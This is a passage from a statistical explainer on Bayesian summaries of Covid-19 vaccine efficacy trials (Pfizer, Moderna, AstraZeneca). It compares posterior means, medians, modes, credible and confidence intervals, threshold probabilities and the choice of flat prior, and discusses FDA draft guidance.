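If we knew VE exactly, the answer in their model would be VE itself. We don't know it, so we have to consider each possible value, take the probability of shielding at that value, and weight it by how plausible the value is. If VE were equally likely to be 90% or 98%, for example, the probability would be half of 90% plus half of 98%, or 94%. With a continuous posterior f(VE), the sum becomes an integral:

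P(shielded) = ∫ VE · f(VE) dVE, taken from 0 to 1

This integral defines the posterior mean. For Pfizer, the probability that an exposed vaccinated person becomes a case is therefore 5.6%, compared with the 5.0% that the reported efficacy suggests. For AstraZeneca's low-dose group it is 13.9%, compared with 10%.

The argument uses only the rules of probability and the model, so it needs neither a loss function nor the peak of the posterior. As a check for readers who prefer simulations to integrals, D'Agostini and Esposito suggest adding one vaccinated person who is certain to be exposed, and recording whether that person becomes infected in each run. The share of runs without an infection comes out at the mean of the simulated VEs.

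### The rule of succession

The simplest case of this reasoning is an event with an unknown probability p that has occurred x times in n independent trials. D'Agostini and Esposito trace the problem back to Bayes and Laplace. If the prior for p is flat, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood, pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ. The probability that the event occurs next time is the mean of p:

P(next) = ∫ p · pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ dp / ∫ pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ dp

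The denominator rescales the posterior so that its total probability is one. Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and both have the standard form

∫ pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ dp = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!

for whole numbers a and b. The numerator has a = x + 1 and b = n − x, so it equals (x + 1)!(n − x)!/(n + 2)!. The denominator has a = x and b = n − x, so it equals x!(n − x)!/(n + 1)!. After cancelling, we get

P(next) = (x + 1) / (n + 2)

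Under a flat prior, the posterior mean follows the rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the record and then takes the observed proportion. Eight successes in ten trials give a mean of 9/12, or 75%, and a mode of 80%. With no trials the mean is 50%, and it stays below 100% even after an unbroken run of successes.

We can apply the rule to the vaccine trials using the number of vaccinated people who were exposed. In D'Agostini and Esposito's analysis of the Pfizer trial, this number was about 160, and 8 of them became cases. If exactly 160 were exposed, the vaccine protected 152 of them, and the rule gives 153/162, or 94.4%, the same as the mean from their full simulation.

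In AstraZeneca's low-dose group, about 29 vaccinated people were exposed and 3 became cases, so the rule gives 27/31, or 87.1%. The simulation gives a lower figure, 86.1%, because the number exposed is uncertain (29 ± 8) and equal errors in either direction don't cancel out. If only 21 were exposed, the rule would give 82.6%, 4.5 points lower. If 37 were exposed, it would give 89.7%, only 2.6 points higher.

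### Forecasting infections

D'Agostini and Esposito next imagine vaccinating 100,000 people in a new population, each with a hypothetical 1% chance of exposure. They assume that the 100,000 are a small part of the population, so that vaccinating them doesn't slow the epidemic.

On average, 1,000 of these people will be exposed. With Pfizer's mean VE of 94.4%, the expected number of infections is 1,000 × 0.056, or 56. With the reported 95.0%, it is 50.

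If VE were known to be exactly 94.4%, the number of infections would follow a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of 7.5. This is the ordinary luck of who meets the virus and whom the vaccine fails to protect. But VE has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and with 1,000 exposed people, each point is worth 10 infections. Uncertainty about VE therefore contributes a standard deviation of 19 infections. Independent sources of uncertainty combine through their squares, so the total is

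√(7.5² + 19²) = 20.4

The forecast is then 56 ± 20, with a longer tail towards high numbers because the VE posterior has a longer tail towards low efficacies. The two forecasts differ by six infections, less than a third of this standard deviation. D'Agostini and Esposito also made the chance of exposure uncertain by a tenth of its value, which increased the standard deviation only slightly, to 21.3.

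Vaccinating more people doesn't average out the uncertainty about VE, because if the vaccine is slightly worse than expected, it is worse for everyone who receives it. With a million people instead of 100,000, the expected number would be 560. Chance would contribute a standard deviation of about 24, which is smaller relative to the total, but uncertainty about VE would contribute 190.

Applying the same formulas to the other trials gives this comparison:

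| Trial | Expected infections, from the mean | Expected infections, from the reported VE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 56 | 50 | 20 |
| Moderna, final | 65 | 59 | 21 |
| AstraZeneca, low dose then standard dose | 139 | 100 | 76 |
| AstraZeneca, two standard doses | 401 | 379 | 92 |

The gap is largest for AstraZeneca's low-dose group, which had 3 cases against 30 in the control group. The mean implies 39% more infections than the reported efficacy does, compared with 12% more for Pfizer and 6% more for the two standard doses. The proportional gap is roughly one divided by the number of cases in the vaccine group, because the mean effectively adds one case to that group. A health service that planned for 100 infections might run badly short of treatments, but relying on the mean of 139 would also be unwise because the standard deviation is 76.

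### One shielding probability for everyone?

The model assumes that the vaccine has the same probability of shielding every person at every exposure, including new people. A trial instead measures the ratio of two groups' infection rates. Gasparini notes that the probability of infection varies from patient to patient, and interprets VE as an average, the fraction of infections that vaccination prevented.

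The distinction matters when people are exposed to the virus repeatedly. *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate* contrasts two extreme types of vaccine. A "leaky" vaccine reduces everyone's risk at each exposure by the same proportion, while an "all-or-none" vaccine protects some people completely and others not at all. Suppose each type blocks 90% of infections at a first exposure. After ten exposures that would each infect an unprotected person, 65% of people with the leaky vaccine will have been infected (one minus 0.9¹⁰), but still only 10% of those with the all-or-none vaccine. "The probability that the vaccine shields you" is therefore an incomplete description, because it depends on the number of exposures.

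In the 2020 trials this made little difference. Fewer than 1% of Pfizer's placebo group became cases, so second exposures of this kind must have been rare, and the different definitions of efficacy give nearly the same value. Blinding also helps, because if participants don't know which injection they received, both groups should be exposed to the virus equally often. *Some principles for using epidemiologic study results to parameterize transmission models* explains that exposure then "factors out of the ratio", so we can read a trial's VE as protection given exposure. Combining that VE with contact-tracing data to predict infections in another population requires strong assumptions, including that the vaccine's effect is much the same for different people.

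D'Agostini and Esposito's argument still works if protection differs between people, as long as we know nothing about a new person except that they come from the same population. Suppose the vaccine protects 90% of people with a probability of 98%, and the other 10% with a probability of 60%. The right probability for the new person is the average, 94.2%. If we are uncertain about the average, we use its posterior mean. The argument fails for a person we know to be in the less protected group. *Test-Negative Designs with Multiple Testing Sources* reports that most vaccine studies find little evidence of effectiveness varying between subgroups, but that immunocompromised patients are a major exception, so a doctor shouldn't tell such a patient that their chance of protection is 94.4%.

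The expected number of cases among vaccinated people is the background rate times their follow-up time times the rate ratio, so a forecast for a whole population doesn't need the idea of shielding. If our uncertainty about the new population's background rate is unrelated to our uncertainty about the vaccine, we can replace the rate ratio with its posterior mean, which is one minus the mean VE. The mean VE is therefore the right number for predicting infections even on Gasparini's definition, provided that the vaccine works as well in the new population as in the trial. D'Agostini and Esposito leave aside effectiveness in the real world, which depends on several other factors.

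This reasoning applies to quantities that change in proportion to VE, as the number of infections does. For other quantities, such as how many times more likely an unvaccinated person is to fall ill, we would have to redo the averaging on that scale.

### How far the mean depends on the prior

The prior affects the posterior mean, and the effect can be large when there are few cases. For AstraZeneca's low-dose group, the mean is 3.9 points below the observed 90.0%. This reduction comes from averaging the likelihood over a flat prior, not from anything in the results.

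An analyst who expects a vaccine in a large final trial to be good might use a prior that weights each VE in proportion to 1/(1 − VE), with a flat prior on the background rate. The posterior mean of the rate ratio is then x/y, apart from a negligible correction for excluding negative efficacies. For the low-dose group this is 3/30, so the posterior mean of VE is 90.0%, the figure AstraZeneca reported. (The prior rises without limit near 100%, but the posterior is proper as long as the vaccine group has at least one case.) The mean is therefore not always below the reported figure. It was below in all of D'Agostini and Esposito's results because they used a prior flat in VE.

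A similar problem arises if we ask how accurate the mode and the mean would be in repeated trials. Suppose that VE is really 90%, and that many small trials each expect 30 control cases and 3 vaccinated cases. The observed efficacies would average about 89.6%, while the flat-prior means would average about 85.7%. A frequentist would reasonably call the mean biased. D'Agostini and Esposito would have to reply that we don't know that VE is 90%. If we ran trials of many different vaccines, with true efficacies spread evenly from 0 to 100%, forecasts from the means would be right on average, while forecasts from the modes would predict too few infections. But that even spread is the flat prior, and D'Agostini and Esposito themselves say it is not a good description of vaccines that reach a final trial.

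*Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance for companies from the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives the posterior mean with a credible interval as its example of how to estimate a treatment's effect. It also warns that when the data contain little information, a prior meant to be uninformative may strongly affect the estimates. The FDA asks companies to report how the results change under other reasonable priors.

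With more cases, the choice between the mode and the mean matters much less, and Pfizer's gap of 0.6 points is small compared with the uncertainty. D'Agostini and Esposito admit that their point is mostly methodological for the main results. They would have published 94% for Pfizer instead of 95.0%, after what they consider reasonable rounding, and that difference could have changed few decisions about using the vaccine.

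### Choosing a number for a purpose

The mode under a flat prior is suitable for reporting what was observed in the trial. A journal's results table should let readers check the figure against the counts, combine it with other trials and apply their own priors. A mode of 90.0%, reported with the counts 3 and 30, is more useful for these purposes than the mean of 86.1%. It would be clearer to call the 90.0% the observed efficacy than the most probable efficacy.

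The mean suits predictions, so it is the number to give a typical vaccinated person who asks about their chance of protection, or a health service that wants to know how many infections to expect. If the trial had few cases, the mean should come with the prior used to calculate it. The health service will also need the standard deviation, and it should order more treatments than it expects to need if running out is worse than having some left over.

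## The median, the credible interval and the probability of passing a threshold

For AstraZeneca's low-dose group, the priors that D'Agostini and Esposito used give a posterior median VE of 87.6%, so efficacy is equally likely to be above or below that. Unlike the mean and the mode, the median stays the same if we express efficacy another way, such as a rate ratio.

### Absolute error and unequal costs

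Suppose that the cost of an estimate is its distance from the truth, so that an error of eight points costs four times as much as an error of two. Let d be the VE we report and F(d) the posterior probability that the true VE is below d. If we raise d by a small amount ε, the error grows by ε when the truth is below d and shrinks by ε when it is above. The expected error changes by

ε · F(d) − ε · (1 − F(d)) = ε · (2F(d) − 1)

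This is negative as long as F(d) is below one half, so raising the estimate reduces the expected absolute error until half the probability lies below the estimate, and increases it after that. The median therefore has the smallest expected absolute error. It depends only on how much probability lies on each side, so, like the mode, it doesn't move if the low efficacies in the tail become lower still.

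Overestimating a vaccine may be worse than underestimating it. Let each point of overestimation cost o and each point of underestimation cost u. Raising d by ε then changes the expected cost by

ε · [o · F(d) − u · (1 − F(d))]

which is zero when F(d) = u/(u + o). Equal costs give the median again. If overestimates cost three times as much, the best estimate is the lower quartile, the value with a quarter of the probability below it.

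A health service might be in this position if running out of treatments is three times as bad as having some left over. For the low-dose group, the lower quartile is a VE of 82.4%. If 1,000 vaccinated people were exposed, the service would plan for 176 infections, compared with 139 from the mean and 124 from the median. Chance would add a little more uncertainty. For Pfizer, the lower quartile is 93.5%, about one percentage point below the mean.

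### Changing the scale

A VE of 90% means that unvaccinated people fall ill ten times as often as vaccinated people. In general, the multiple is 1/(1 − VE). We can summarise the low-dose posterior on either scale without changing the prior or the data:

| Summary | VE | Multiple | VE implied by the multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 90.3% | 5.8 | 82.8% |
| Median | 87.6% | 8.1 | 87.6% |
| Mean | 86.2% | 10.0 | 90.0% |

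The order of the mode and the mean reverses when efficacy is converted to a multiple. An efficacy of 98% is only eight points above 90%, but it corresponds to a multiple of 50 instead of 10, so high efficacies pull the mean multiple up. The mode moves because converting to another scale stretches some parts of the curve more than others, which lowers the density where the curve is stretched and raises it where the curve is compressed.

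Converting the median gives the median on the new scale, because the conversion keeps values in the same order. If half the probability is below a VE of 87.6%, half is below a multiple of 8.1. This also works for a function that reverses the order, such as the rate ratio 1 − VE, because half the probability is still on each side of the converted value. Other quantiles convert in the same way, except that reversing the order turns a lower quartile into an upper one.

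The median therefore minimises expected absolute error on all of these scales, whereas the best estimate under squared error depends on the scale.

Gasparini applies this to Pfizer's prior, whose mean case share of 0.4118 corresponds to a VE of 30%. However, converting the mean case share to a VE doesn't give the mean VE. Under this prior, the median VE is 41%, and the mean VE is minus infinity because the prior puts enough weight on case shares near one, where the rate ratio grows without limit. Gasparini suggests setting the median case share to 0.4118 instead, which changes the first parameter of the beta distribution from 0.70 to 0.78. With 170 cases, this would hardly affect the posterior. Gasparini also suggests that Pfizer used 0.700102 rather than 0.7 because someone probably rounded 0.4117647 to 0.4118 before solving for the parameter.

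Forecasts of infections still need the mean. In the example above, the median would predict 15 too few.

### Pfizer's interval, step by step

A single number doesn't show how uncertain the efficacy is, so Pfizer published a 95% credible interval from 90.3% to 97.6%. For the Beta(8.7, 163) posterior, the central (equal-tailed) 95% interval for the case share runs from 2.3% to 8.8%.

Gasparini shows how to convert these limits to VE while allowing for the slightly different follow-up times. Write s_v and s_c for the person-years in the vaccine and control groups. The expected numbers of cases are proportional to s_v(1 − VE) and s_c, so

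θ = s_v(1 − VE) / [s_v(1 − VE) + s_c]

and solving for VE gives

VE = 1 − [θ/(1 − θ)] · (s_c/s_v)

With 2,222 person-years in the control group and 2,214 in the vaccine group, the last factor is 1.0036. The upper limit for the case share gives the lower limit for VE:

1 − (0.088/0.912) × 1.0036 = 90.3%

The lower limit for the case share gives the upper limit for VE:

1 − (0.023/0.977) × 1.0036 = 97.6%

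The correction for follow-up moves each end by less than 0.04 points.

### The highest-density interval

Many other intervals hold 95% of the probability. In a highest-density interval, every value has a posterior density at least as high as that of any value outside it. If the posterior curve has a single peak, this is the shortest 95% interval. To find it, we lower a horizontal line from the peak until the values where the curve is above the line hold 95% of the probability.

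For Pfizer's VE, the highest-density interval runs from 90.9% to 97.9%. It is 7.1 points wide, compared with 7.3 for the equal-tailed interval, and it lies further to the right because the long tail is on the left. Of the total probability, 3.9% lies below the interval and 1.1% lies above it.

Changing the scale can change the highest-density interval but not the equal-tailed interval, because the ends of the latter are quantiles. Statisticians often work with the logarithm of the rate ratio, because its distribution is closer to a normal curve. If we find the highest-density interval on that scale and convert it to VE, we get 90.0% to 97.5%. The equal-tailed interval is 90.3% to 97.6% whichever scale we start from. A company that reports a highest-density interval therefore has to state the scale as well as the probability.

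For Pfizer these differences are less than a percentage point and would not affect any decision. The equal-tailed interval seems the better default for efficacy, because readers often convert it to a rate ratio and because each end is easy to interpret. There is a 2.5% probability that the VE is below 90.3%, and the same probability that it is above 97.6%.

### What the 95% refers to

Pfizer's credible interval means that, given the prior, the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the vaccine's VE lies between 90.3% and 97.6%.

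Moderna's final 95% interval, from 89.3% to 96.8%, is a confidence interval rather than a credible interval. The 95% in a confidence interval describes how reliable the procedure would be over many repeated trials, as Ji (2026) explains in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*. Frequentists treat the true VE as a fixed number, so they don't assign a probability to its being in the interval they got.

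In practice the two kinds of interval can be almost the same. This table compares D'Agostini and Esposito's credible intervals, from flat priors, with the published ones:

| Trial | Flat-prior credible interval | Published interval | Type published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 90.0–97.5% | 90.3–97.6% | Credible |
| Moderna, interim | 86.6–97.6% | 86.5–97.8% | Confidence |
| Moderna, final | 89.2–96.7% | 89.3–96.8% | Confidence |
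| AstraZeneca, low dose then standard dose | 67.8–96.4% | 67.4–97.0% | Confidence |
| AstraZeneca, two standard doses | 40.0–75.0% | 41.0–75.7% | Confidence |

The ends of the intervals never differ by more than a point. Someone who misread Moderna's confidence interval as having a 95% probability of containing the true efficacy would therefore have been close to the flat-prior result. D'Agostini and Esposito accept that this reading often works for routine measurements, but insist that it is not what a confidence interval means.

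### Three intervals from one family of curves

Gasparini, Di Trani and Ratta (2026), in *New, Shorter Small-Sample Intervals for Vaccine Efficacy*, make the resemblance easy to understand. They write two Bayesian intervals and a frequentist one as quantiles of beta distributions, with x cases in the vaccine group and y in the control group:

| Interval for the case share | Lower limit: 2.5% quantile of | Upper limit: 97.5% quantile of |
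|---|---|---|
| Pfizer's prior | Beta(x + 0.7, y + 1) | Beta(x + 0.7, y + 1) |
| Improper prior | Beta(x, y) | Beta(x, y) |
| Clopper–Pearson | Beta(x, y + 1) | Beta(x + 1, y) |

The improper prior adds nothing to either count. The Clopper–Pearson interval is a confidence interval and uses no prior. It contains every case share that would give the observed split, or one more extreme in the same direction, a probability of at least 2.5%. The beta distributions appear because sums of binomial probabilities equal areas under beta curves.

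Compared with the improper prior, the Clopper–Pearson method adds one case to the control group to calculate the upper limit on efficacy, and one case to the vaccine group to calculate the lower limit. Its interval is therefore always the widest of the three, but the extra case makes little difference when there are many cases.

The next table applies the formulas to Pfizer's whole trial and to two of its subgroups, and converts the results to VE:

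| Group | Cases (vaccine : control) | Pfizer's prior | Improper prior | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trial | 8 : 162 | 90.3–97.6% | 90.9–97.9% | 90.0–97.9% |
| Over 65 | 1 : 19 | 71.7–99.2% | 78.4–99.9% | 66.7–99.9% |
| Brazil | 1 : 8 | 29.6–98.4% | 42.4–99.7% | 8.3–99.7% |

In the whole trial, the intervals agree to within a percentage point. In Brazil, the lower limit is 42%, 30% or 8% depending on the method, although the observed efficacy is 87.7% for all three. The Brazilian subgroup had 2,250 participants, but the case-share model uses only the nine who fell ill.

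In its report on the trial after about six months, Pfizer switched from a Bayesian method to Clopper–Pearson intervals. By then there were 77 cases in the vaccine group and 850 in the control group, and the interval was 89.0–93.2%. The Bayesian method would have given 89.0–93.1%.

### How often flat-prior intervals contain the truth

We can also judge a credible interval by its coverage, the share of repeated trials in which it would contain the true value. Frequentists care about this most, but a Bayesian should also want to know whether an interval would often miss.

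No simple method can have exactly 95% coverage for every case share, because the number of cases must be a whole number. As the true value moves past the end of one of the possible intervals, the coverage jumps. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives an example for the standard textbook interval, which is the observed proportion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. When the true proportion is 0.5%, the coverage of the nominal 95% interval is 94.5% with 591 observations and 79.2% with 592.

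Flat-prior intervals are much better than that on average. *Interval Estimators for a Binomial Proportion* (Pires and Amado, 2008) compares twenty methods for samples of 10 to 1,000 and reports that the uniform-prior interval has an average coverage of 95% but a minimum of about 79%. The correct average is guaranteed because Pires and Amado averaged over proportions spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is the same distribution as the prior.

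The low coverage occurs near the ends of the scale, where vaccine trials can end up. Suppose a trial has 50 cases and the true VE is 99.6%. There is an 82% probability that none of the cases is vaccinated, and an interval that starts at a case share of zero then includes the true VE. If one case is vaccinated, the flat-prior interval goes up only to a VE of 99.5% and misses the true value, and with more vaccinated cases it misses by more. The coverage is therefore 82%, and it falls to about 79% as the true VE approaches 99.5%, the upper end of the one-case interval.

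Brown and colleagues studied a different default prior, the Jeffreys prior, which for a proportion is Beta(1/2, 1/2). They recommend its equal-tailed interval and Wilson's frequentist interval for samples of 40 or fewer. Pires and Amado put the Jeffreys interval's lowest coverage at 87%, better than the uniform prior's but well short of 95%. The Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage never falls below 95%, but it is wider. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless that guarantee is essential.

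The evidence on highest-density intervals is mixed. Brown and colleagues found that these intervals have worse coverage than equal-tailed ones under the Jeffreys prior, but Pires and Amado found that they avoid the sharp drops in coverage near 0 and 1 under the uniform prior.

For efficacies like those of the Covid-19 vaccines, the practical risk is small. Gasparini and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials for each of several scenarios. With a true VE of 90% and 40 expected cases, the interval from Pfizer's prior contained the true VE in 95.5% of trials and the Clopper–Pearson interval in 97.7%. With 160 expected cases, the figures were 94.8% and 96.2%. Gasparini and colleagues also propose a new Bayesian interval that models the follow-up times as well as the cases. For Brazil, it runs from 38.1% to 98.5%, which is 12% narrower than the interval from Pfizer's prior, but for the whole trial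 the two are nearly identical.

So the choice of interval matters in a subgroup with ten cases. A regulator who needs protection against the worst case has good reason to ask for the Clopper–Pearson interval. Someone with a defensible prior can use the narrower Bayesian interval, provided readers know how much of its precision comes from the prior.

### The probability of passing a threshold

Often we want to know whether a vaccine is good enough, and we can calculate the probability that it is directly from the posterior. For example, the probability that VE is at least 90% is the area under the posterior curve from 90% upwards.

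AstraZeneca reported a vaccine efficacy (VE) of 90.0% for its low-dose group, but D'Agostini and Esposito calculated a probability of only 0.35 that the VE was 90% or more, because most of the left-skewed posterior lies below its peak. The corresponding probability is 0.97 for Pfizer and zero to three decimal places for AstraZeneca's two standard doses.

The probability of passing a threshold adds information to an estimate. For example, Moderna's reported efficacy fell slightly between the interim and final analyses, but the probability that VE was at least 90% rose from 0.88 to 0.95, because the additional cases made a low efficacy less plausible.

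The probability of passing depends heavily on the threshold. For the low-dose group, it is 99.9% at a threshold of 50%, 82% at 80%, 48% at 88% and 35% at 90%. A company that chose the threshold after seeing the data could make the vaccine look nearly certain to pass or more likely to fail than pass, so it has to choose the threshold beforehand. The prior also matters when there are few cases. With the prior that raises the low-dose group's mean to 90.0%, the probability of at least 90% is 59% instead of 35%.

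The FDA decided in advance that a Covid-19 vaccine needed an observed efficacy of at least 50% and a 95% confidence interval with a lower limit above 30%. AstraZeneca's two standard doses would have met both conditions, with an observed efficacy of 62.1% and a lower limit of 41.0%. Under flat priors, the true efficacy has a 99.6% probability of being above 30% but only about an 86% probability of being above 50%. Requiring an observed efficacy above 50% is much weaker than requiring a high probability that the true efficacy is above 50%.

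In its 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials, the FDA describes a general criterion for success:

Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the size of the treatment's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial, and c is the probability required. The FDA describes three ways to choose a and c:

- Set them so that an ineffective treatment would pass in no more than a fixed share of trials, typically 2.5%. In a trial meant to show that a treatment is better than its comparator, a is then zero.
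- Take the posterior probability at face value and decide whether the remaining chance of failure is acceptable. A probability of 0.98 leaves a 2% chance that the treatment doesn't work. This requires a prior that accurately summarises what people knew before the trial.
- Weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against that of rejecting an effective one, and minimise the expected loss.

Limiting the error rate is controversial among Bayesians. Ji reports that the statistician Frank Harrell objects because decision-makers need the probability that a treatment works given the data, whereas an error rate is the probability of a positive result given that the treatment doesn't work. Ji thinks the consequences of tying the first probability to the second need more study. The regulator's position is also understandable, since capping the error rate limits how often ineffective drugs pass,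 even if a company's prior was too optimistic.

### What a trial report should contain

Pfizer's main paper, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, did not make full use of its Bayesian analysis. Ji and Yuan point out that the results table correctly labelled the intervals as credible, but the text introducing the table called 90.3 to 97.6 a "95% confidence interval". The posterior probabilities appeared only in the discussion section.

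Ji and Yuan call this kind of mislabelling pervasive. The three other papers they cite, on shoulder pain after a stroke, a gene variant in breast cancer and the imaging of breast lesions, show that it happens elsewhere but not how often. The wrong label did little harm for Pfizer's main result, because a Clopper–Pearson interval would have been almost the same. In a subgroup like Brazil, a reader who mistook the Bayesian interval for a confidence interval would be relying on a guarantee it doesn't have.

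They make four recommendations for reporting a Bayesian trial:

1. Give the posterior probability of a worthwhile benefit. Under Pfizer's prior, the probability that VE exceeds 30% is more than 0.9999, and the probability that it exceeds 90% is 0.98.
2. Give the credible interval and explain it as a probability statement about the efficacy.
3. Plot the posterior and mark the regulator's thresholds on it.
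4. Publish the complete model, including the prior and the likelihood.

The fourth would have helped Ji and Yuan, who had to reconstruct the model that produced Pfizer's interval. The plot is probably the most useful for other readers, because it shows the skew and lets them judge any threshold they care about. Ji and Yuan also suggest abbreviating the credible interval to "BI", since "CI" could also mean confidence interval, but Ji's guide to the FDA draft, from the same month, uses "CrI".

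The FDA issued that draft, which is not binding and covers many of the same topics, on 12 January 2026. Besides the posterior mean and a credible interval, the FDA mentions using posterior probabilities to evaluate a treatment, such as the probability that the effect is greater than zero. A company's study report should give the estimated effect and its uncertainty and state whether the trial met its preset success criteria. It should also describe the posterior distribution with measures of "location and variation", and compare the model's predictions with the observed data.

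The FDA also wants enough detail for others to repeat the calculations. It asks for the software version and documented code, and for the random seeds if the analysis used Markov chain Monte Carlo. D'Agostini and Esposito would need to report the seeds for their simulation, but anyone with a beta-quantile function can check Pfizer's interval from the prior, the case counts and the follow-up times.

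The draft's section on reporting results allows a company to give the mean, median or mode, and does not require a particular type of credible interval. For Pfizer's vaccine, either 90.3–97.6% or 90.9–97.9% would be an acceptable 95% interval. A company's report therefore needs to name the summary and the type of interval next to the numbers.

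## Flat on which scale? How the prior moves each summary

D'Agostini and Esposito used a prior that was flat in VE. Beta(1, 1) is flat in the case share θ, and a statistician who works with the logarithm of the rate ratio might want a prior that is flat in that logarithm. People call each of these "the flat prior", but they are different distributions. With Pfizer's 8 and 162 cases, they give posterior peaks for VE between 95.1% and 95.7% and posterior means between 94.4% and 95.0%.

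### Changing the scale of a density

A density is an amount of probability per unit of a scale, so stretching the scale lowers it. Suppose VE is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The ranges from 0 to 10% and from 90% to 100% then each have a probability of 0.1. On the scale of the case share θ, the first range becomes 0.474 to 0.5, and the second becomes 0 to 0.091, which is more than three times as wide. Their average densities are therefore 3.8 and 1.1, so a prior that is flat in VE slopes steeply in θ.

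The general rule follows from the same bookkeeping. Let φ be any smooth function of VE that always rises or always falls. A narrow range of VE and the matching range of φ describe the same vaccines, so they must have the same probability. Probability is density times width, which gives

density of φ = density of VE × |dVE/dφ|

The last factor is the size of the change in VE per unit change in φ. For the case share θ, VE = 1 − θ/(1 − θ), so the factor is 1/(1 − θ)². A prior flat in VE from 0 to 100% therefore has density 1/(1 − θ)² in θ, which rises from 1 for a perfect vaccine to 4 for a vaccine with no effect.

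For the log rate ratio, L = ln(1 − VE), the factor is 1 − VE, so a prior flat in VE has a density in L that shrinks towards zero as VE approaches 1.

Applied in reverse, the rule gives a prior flat in θ the density 1/(2 − VE)² in VE. Half of its probability lies below zero, where the vaccine does harm, and its density is four times as high at a VE of 100% as at 0%. A prior flat in L has a density proportional to 1/(1 − VE). It gives the same weight to VEs from 0 to 90%, from 90% to 99%, from 99% to 99.9%, and so on without end, so its total weight is infinite and the prior is improper.

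### When the peak equals the maximum likelihood estimate

The maximum likelihood estimate converts directly from one scale to another, because the likelihood isn't a density for the unknown quantity and so doesn't follow the change-of-variable rule.

With a prior flat in φ, the posterior on the φ scale peaks at the maximum likelihood estimate, just as it does on the VE scale with a prior flat in VE.

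If we look for the peak on some other scale ψ, the posterior density is the likelihood times |dφ/dψ|. The slope of its logarithm is

d(log likelihood)/dψ + d(log |dφ/dψ|)/dψ

The first term is zero at the maximum likelihood estimate, so the peak can be there only if the second term is also zero. The second term is always zero when the conversion is linear, as it is between VE and the rate ratio, because the factor is then constant. When the conversion is curved, the second term is generally not zero, and the peak moves in the direction in which the factor grows.

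The next table shows this for Pfizer's counts with equal follow-up. Each row uses a different flat prior, and each column gives the peak on a different scale. All peaks are reported as VEs.

| Prior | Peak on the VE scale | Peak on the case-share scale | Peak on the log rate ratio scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in VE | 95.06% | 95.00% | 94.41% |
| Flat in case share | 95.12% | 95.06% | 94.48% |
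| Flat in log rate ratio | 95.71% | 95.65% | 95.06% |

The maximum likelihood estimate, 1 − 8/162 = 95.06%, appears only when the prior is flat on the same scale used to find the posterior's peak. Describing maximum likelihood as "Bayes with a flat prior" therefore requires a different prior for each scale on which someone might want the answer. Fisher used this difficulty to argue against uniform priors in general.

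### Priors that return the observed share

The same question has a simple answer for a proportion, such as the share of cases that come from the vaccine group. If x of n cases come from that group and the prior is Beta(a, b), the posterior is Beta(α, β), with α = a + x and β = b + n − x. The question is then which prior makes each summary equal to the observed share, x/n.

| Summary | Value for Beta(α, β) | Prior that returns x/n |
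|---|---|---|
| Mode | (α − 1)/(α + β − 2) | Beta(1, 1) |
| Median | about (α − 1/3)/(α + β − 2/3) | Beta(1/3, 1/3), approximately |
| Mean | α/(α + β) | Beta(0, 0) |

The formula for the mode of a beta posterior subtracts 1 from each parameter, the formula for the median subtracts about a third, and the formula for the mean subtracts nothing. For a summary to match the observed proportion, the prior has to add to each parameter the amount that the formula subtracts.

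Kerman published both the approximation for the median and the "neutral" prior Beta(1/3, 1/3) in 2011. The median of a beta distribution has no simple exact formula in general, so the posterior median under this prior is only close to the observed share. *On the median of the beta distribution* (2026) includes a theorem that Kerman's approximation is below the true median when α is above 1/3 and smaller than β. With the neutral prior, the posterior median is therefore slightly above the observed share whenever the vaccine group has some cases but fewer than the control group. The difference in case share is about 0.001 percentage points for Pfizer and about 0.02 for AstraZeneca's low-dose group.

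According to Lyon (2026), *A simple improvement on Kerman's approximation to the median*, the approximation is at most 3.8% too low when both parameters are at least 1. Lyon reduces the worst error to about 0.2% by replacing α − 1/3 with (α − 1/6)²/α, and likewise for β. This is accurate enough to find a posterior median on a pocket calculator. With a prior flat in VE, Pfizer's posterior for the case share is Beta(9, 161), and the formula gives a median VE of 94.6%, matching Wibbens's numerical result.

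Beta(0, 0) is the Haldane prior. Its density is proportional to

θ⁻¹ · (1 − θ)⁻¹

which is infinite at both ends and has an infinite total. *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior--likelihood discordance* (2014) reaches it by shrinking both beta parameters to zero, and uses it as the baseline against which to measure how much information other priors add. In the vaccine model it is the same as a prior flat in the log rate ratio. With equal follow-up, the rate ratio is θ/(1 − θ), and the rule for changing variables turns a flat density for its logarithm into exactly this formula. The Haldane prior gives a usable posterior only if both groups have at least one case.

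Halfway between Haldane's prior and the uniform one is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), with a density proportional to

1/√(θ(1 − θ))

Jeffreys wanted a rule that would lead to the same prior whatever scale the analyst started from. His rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood distinguishes between neighbouring values. Changing the scale from θ to φ multiplies the Fisher information by (dθ/dφ)², so its square root is multiplied by |dθ/dφ|, the factor that the change-of-variable rule requires. Two analysts who apply Jeffreys's rule on different scales therefore get the same posterior, although they will still disagree about its peak if each takes the peak on their own scale.

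### Five priors for the same trial

The next table compares these priors for two trials, with equal follow-up. The peaks and means are for the density of VE, calculated from the beta parameters with the formulas used earlier for the rate ratio.

| Prior | Pfizer's posterior for θ | Pfizer: peak | Pfizer: mean | Low-dose group: peak | Low-dose group: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in VE | Beta(9, 161) | 95.06% | 94.38% | 90.0% | 85.7% |
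| Flat in case share | Beta(9, 163) | 95.12% | 94.44% | 90.6% | 86.7% |
| Pfizer's prior | Beta(8.7, 163) | 95.30% | 94.63% | 91.6% | 87.7% |
| Jeffreys | Beta(8.5, 162.5) | 95.41% | 94.74% | 92.1% | 88.1% |
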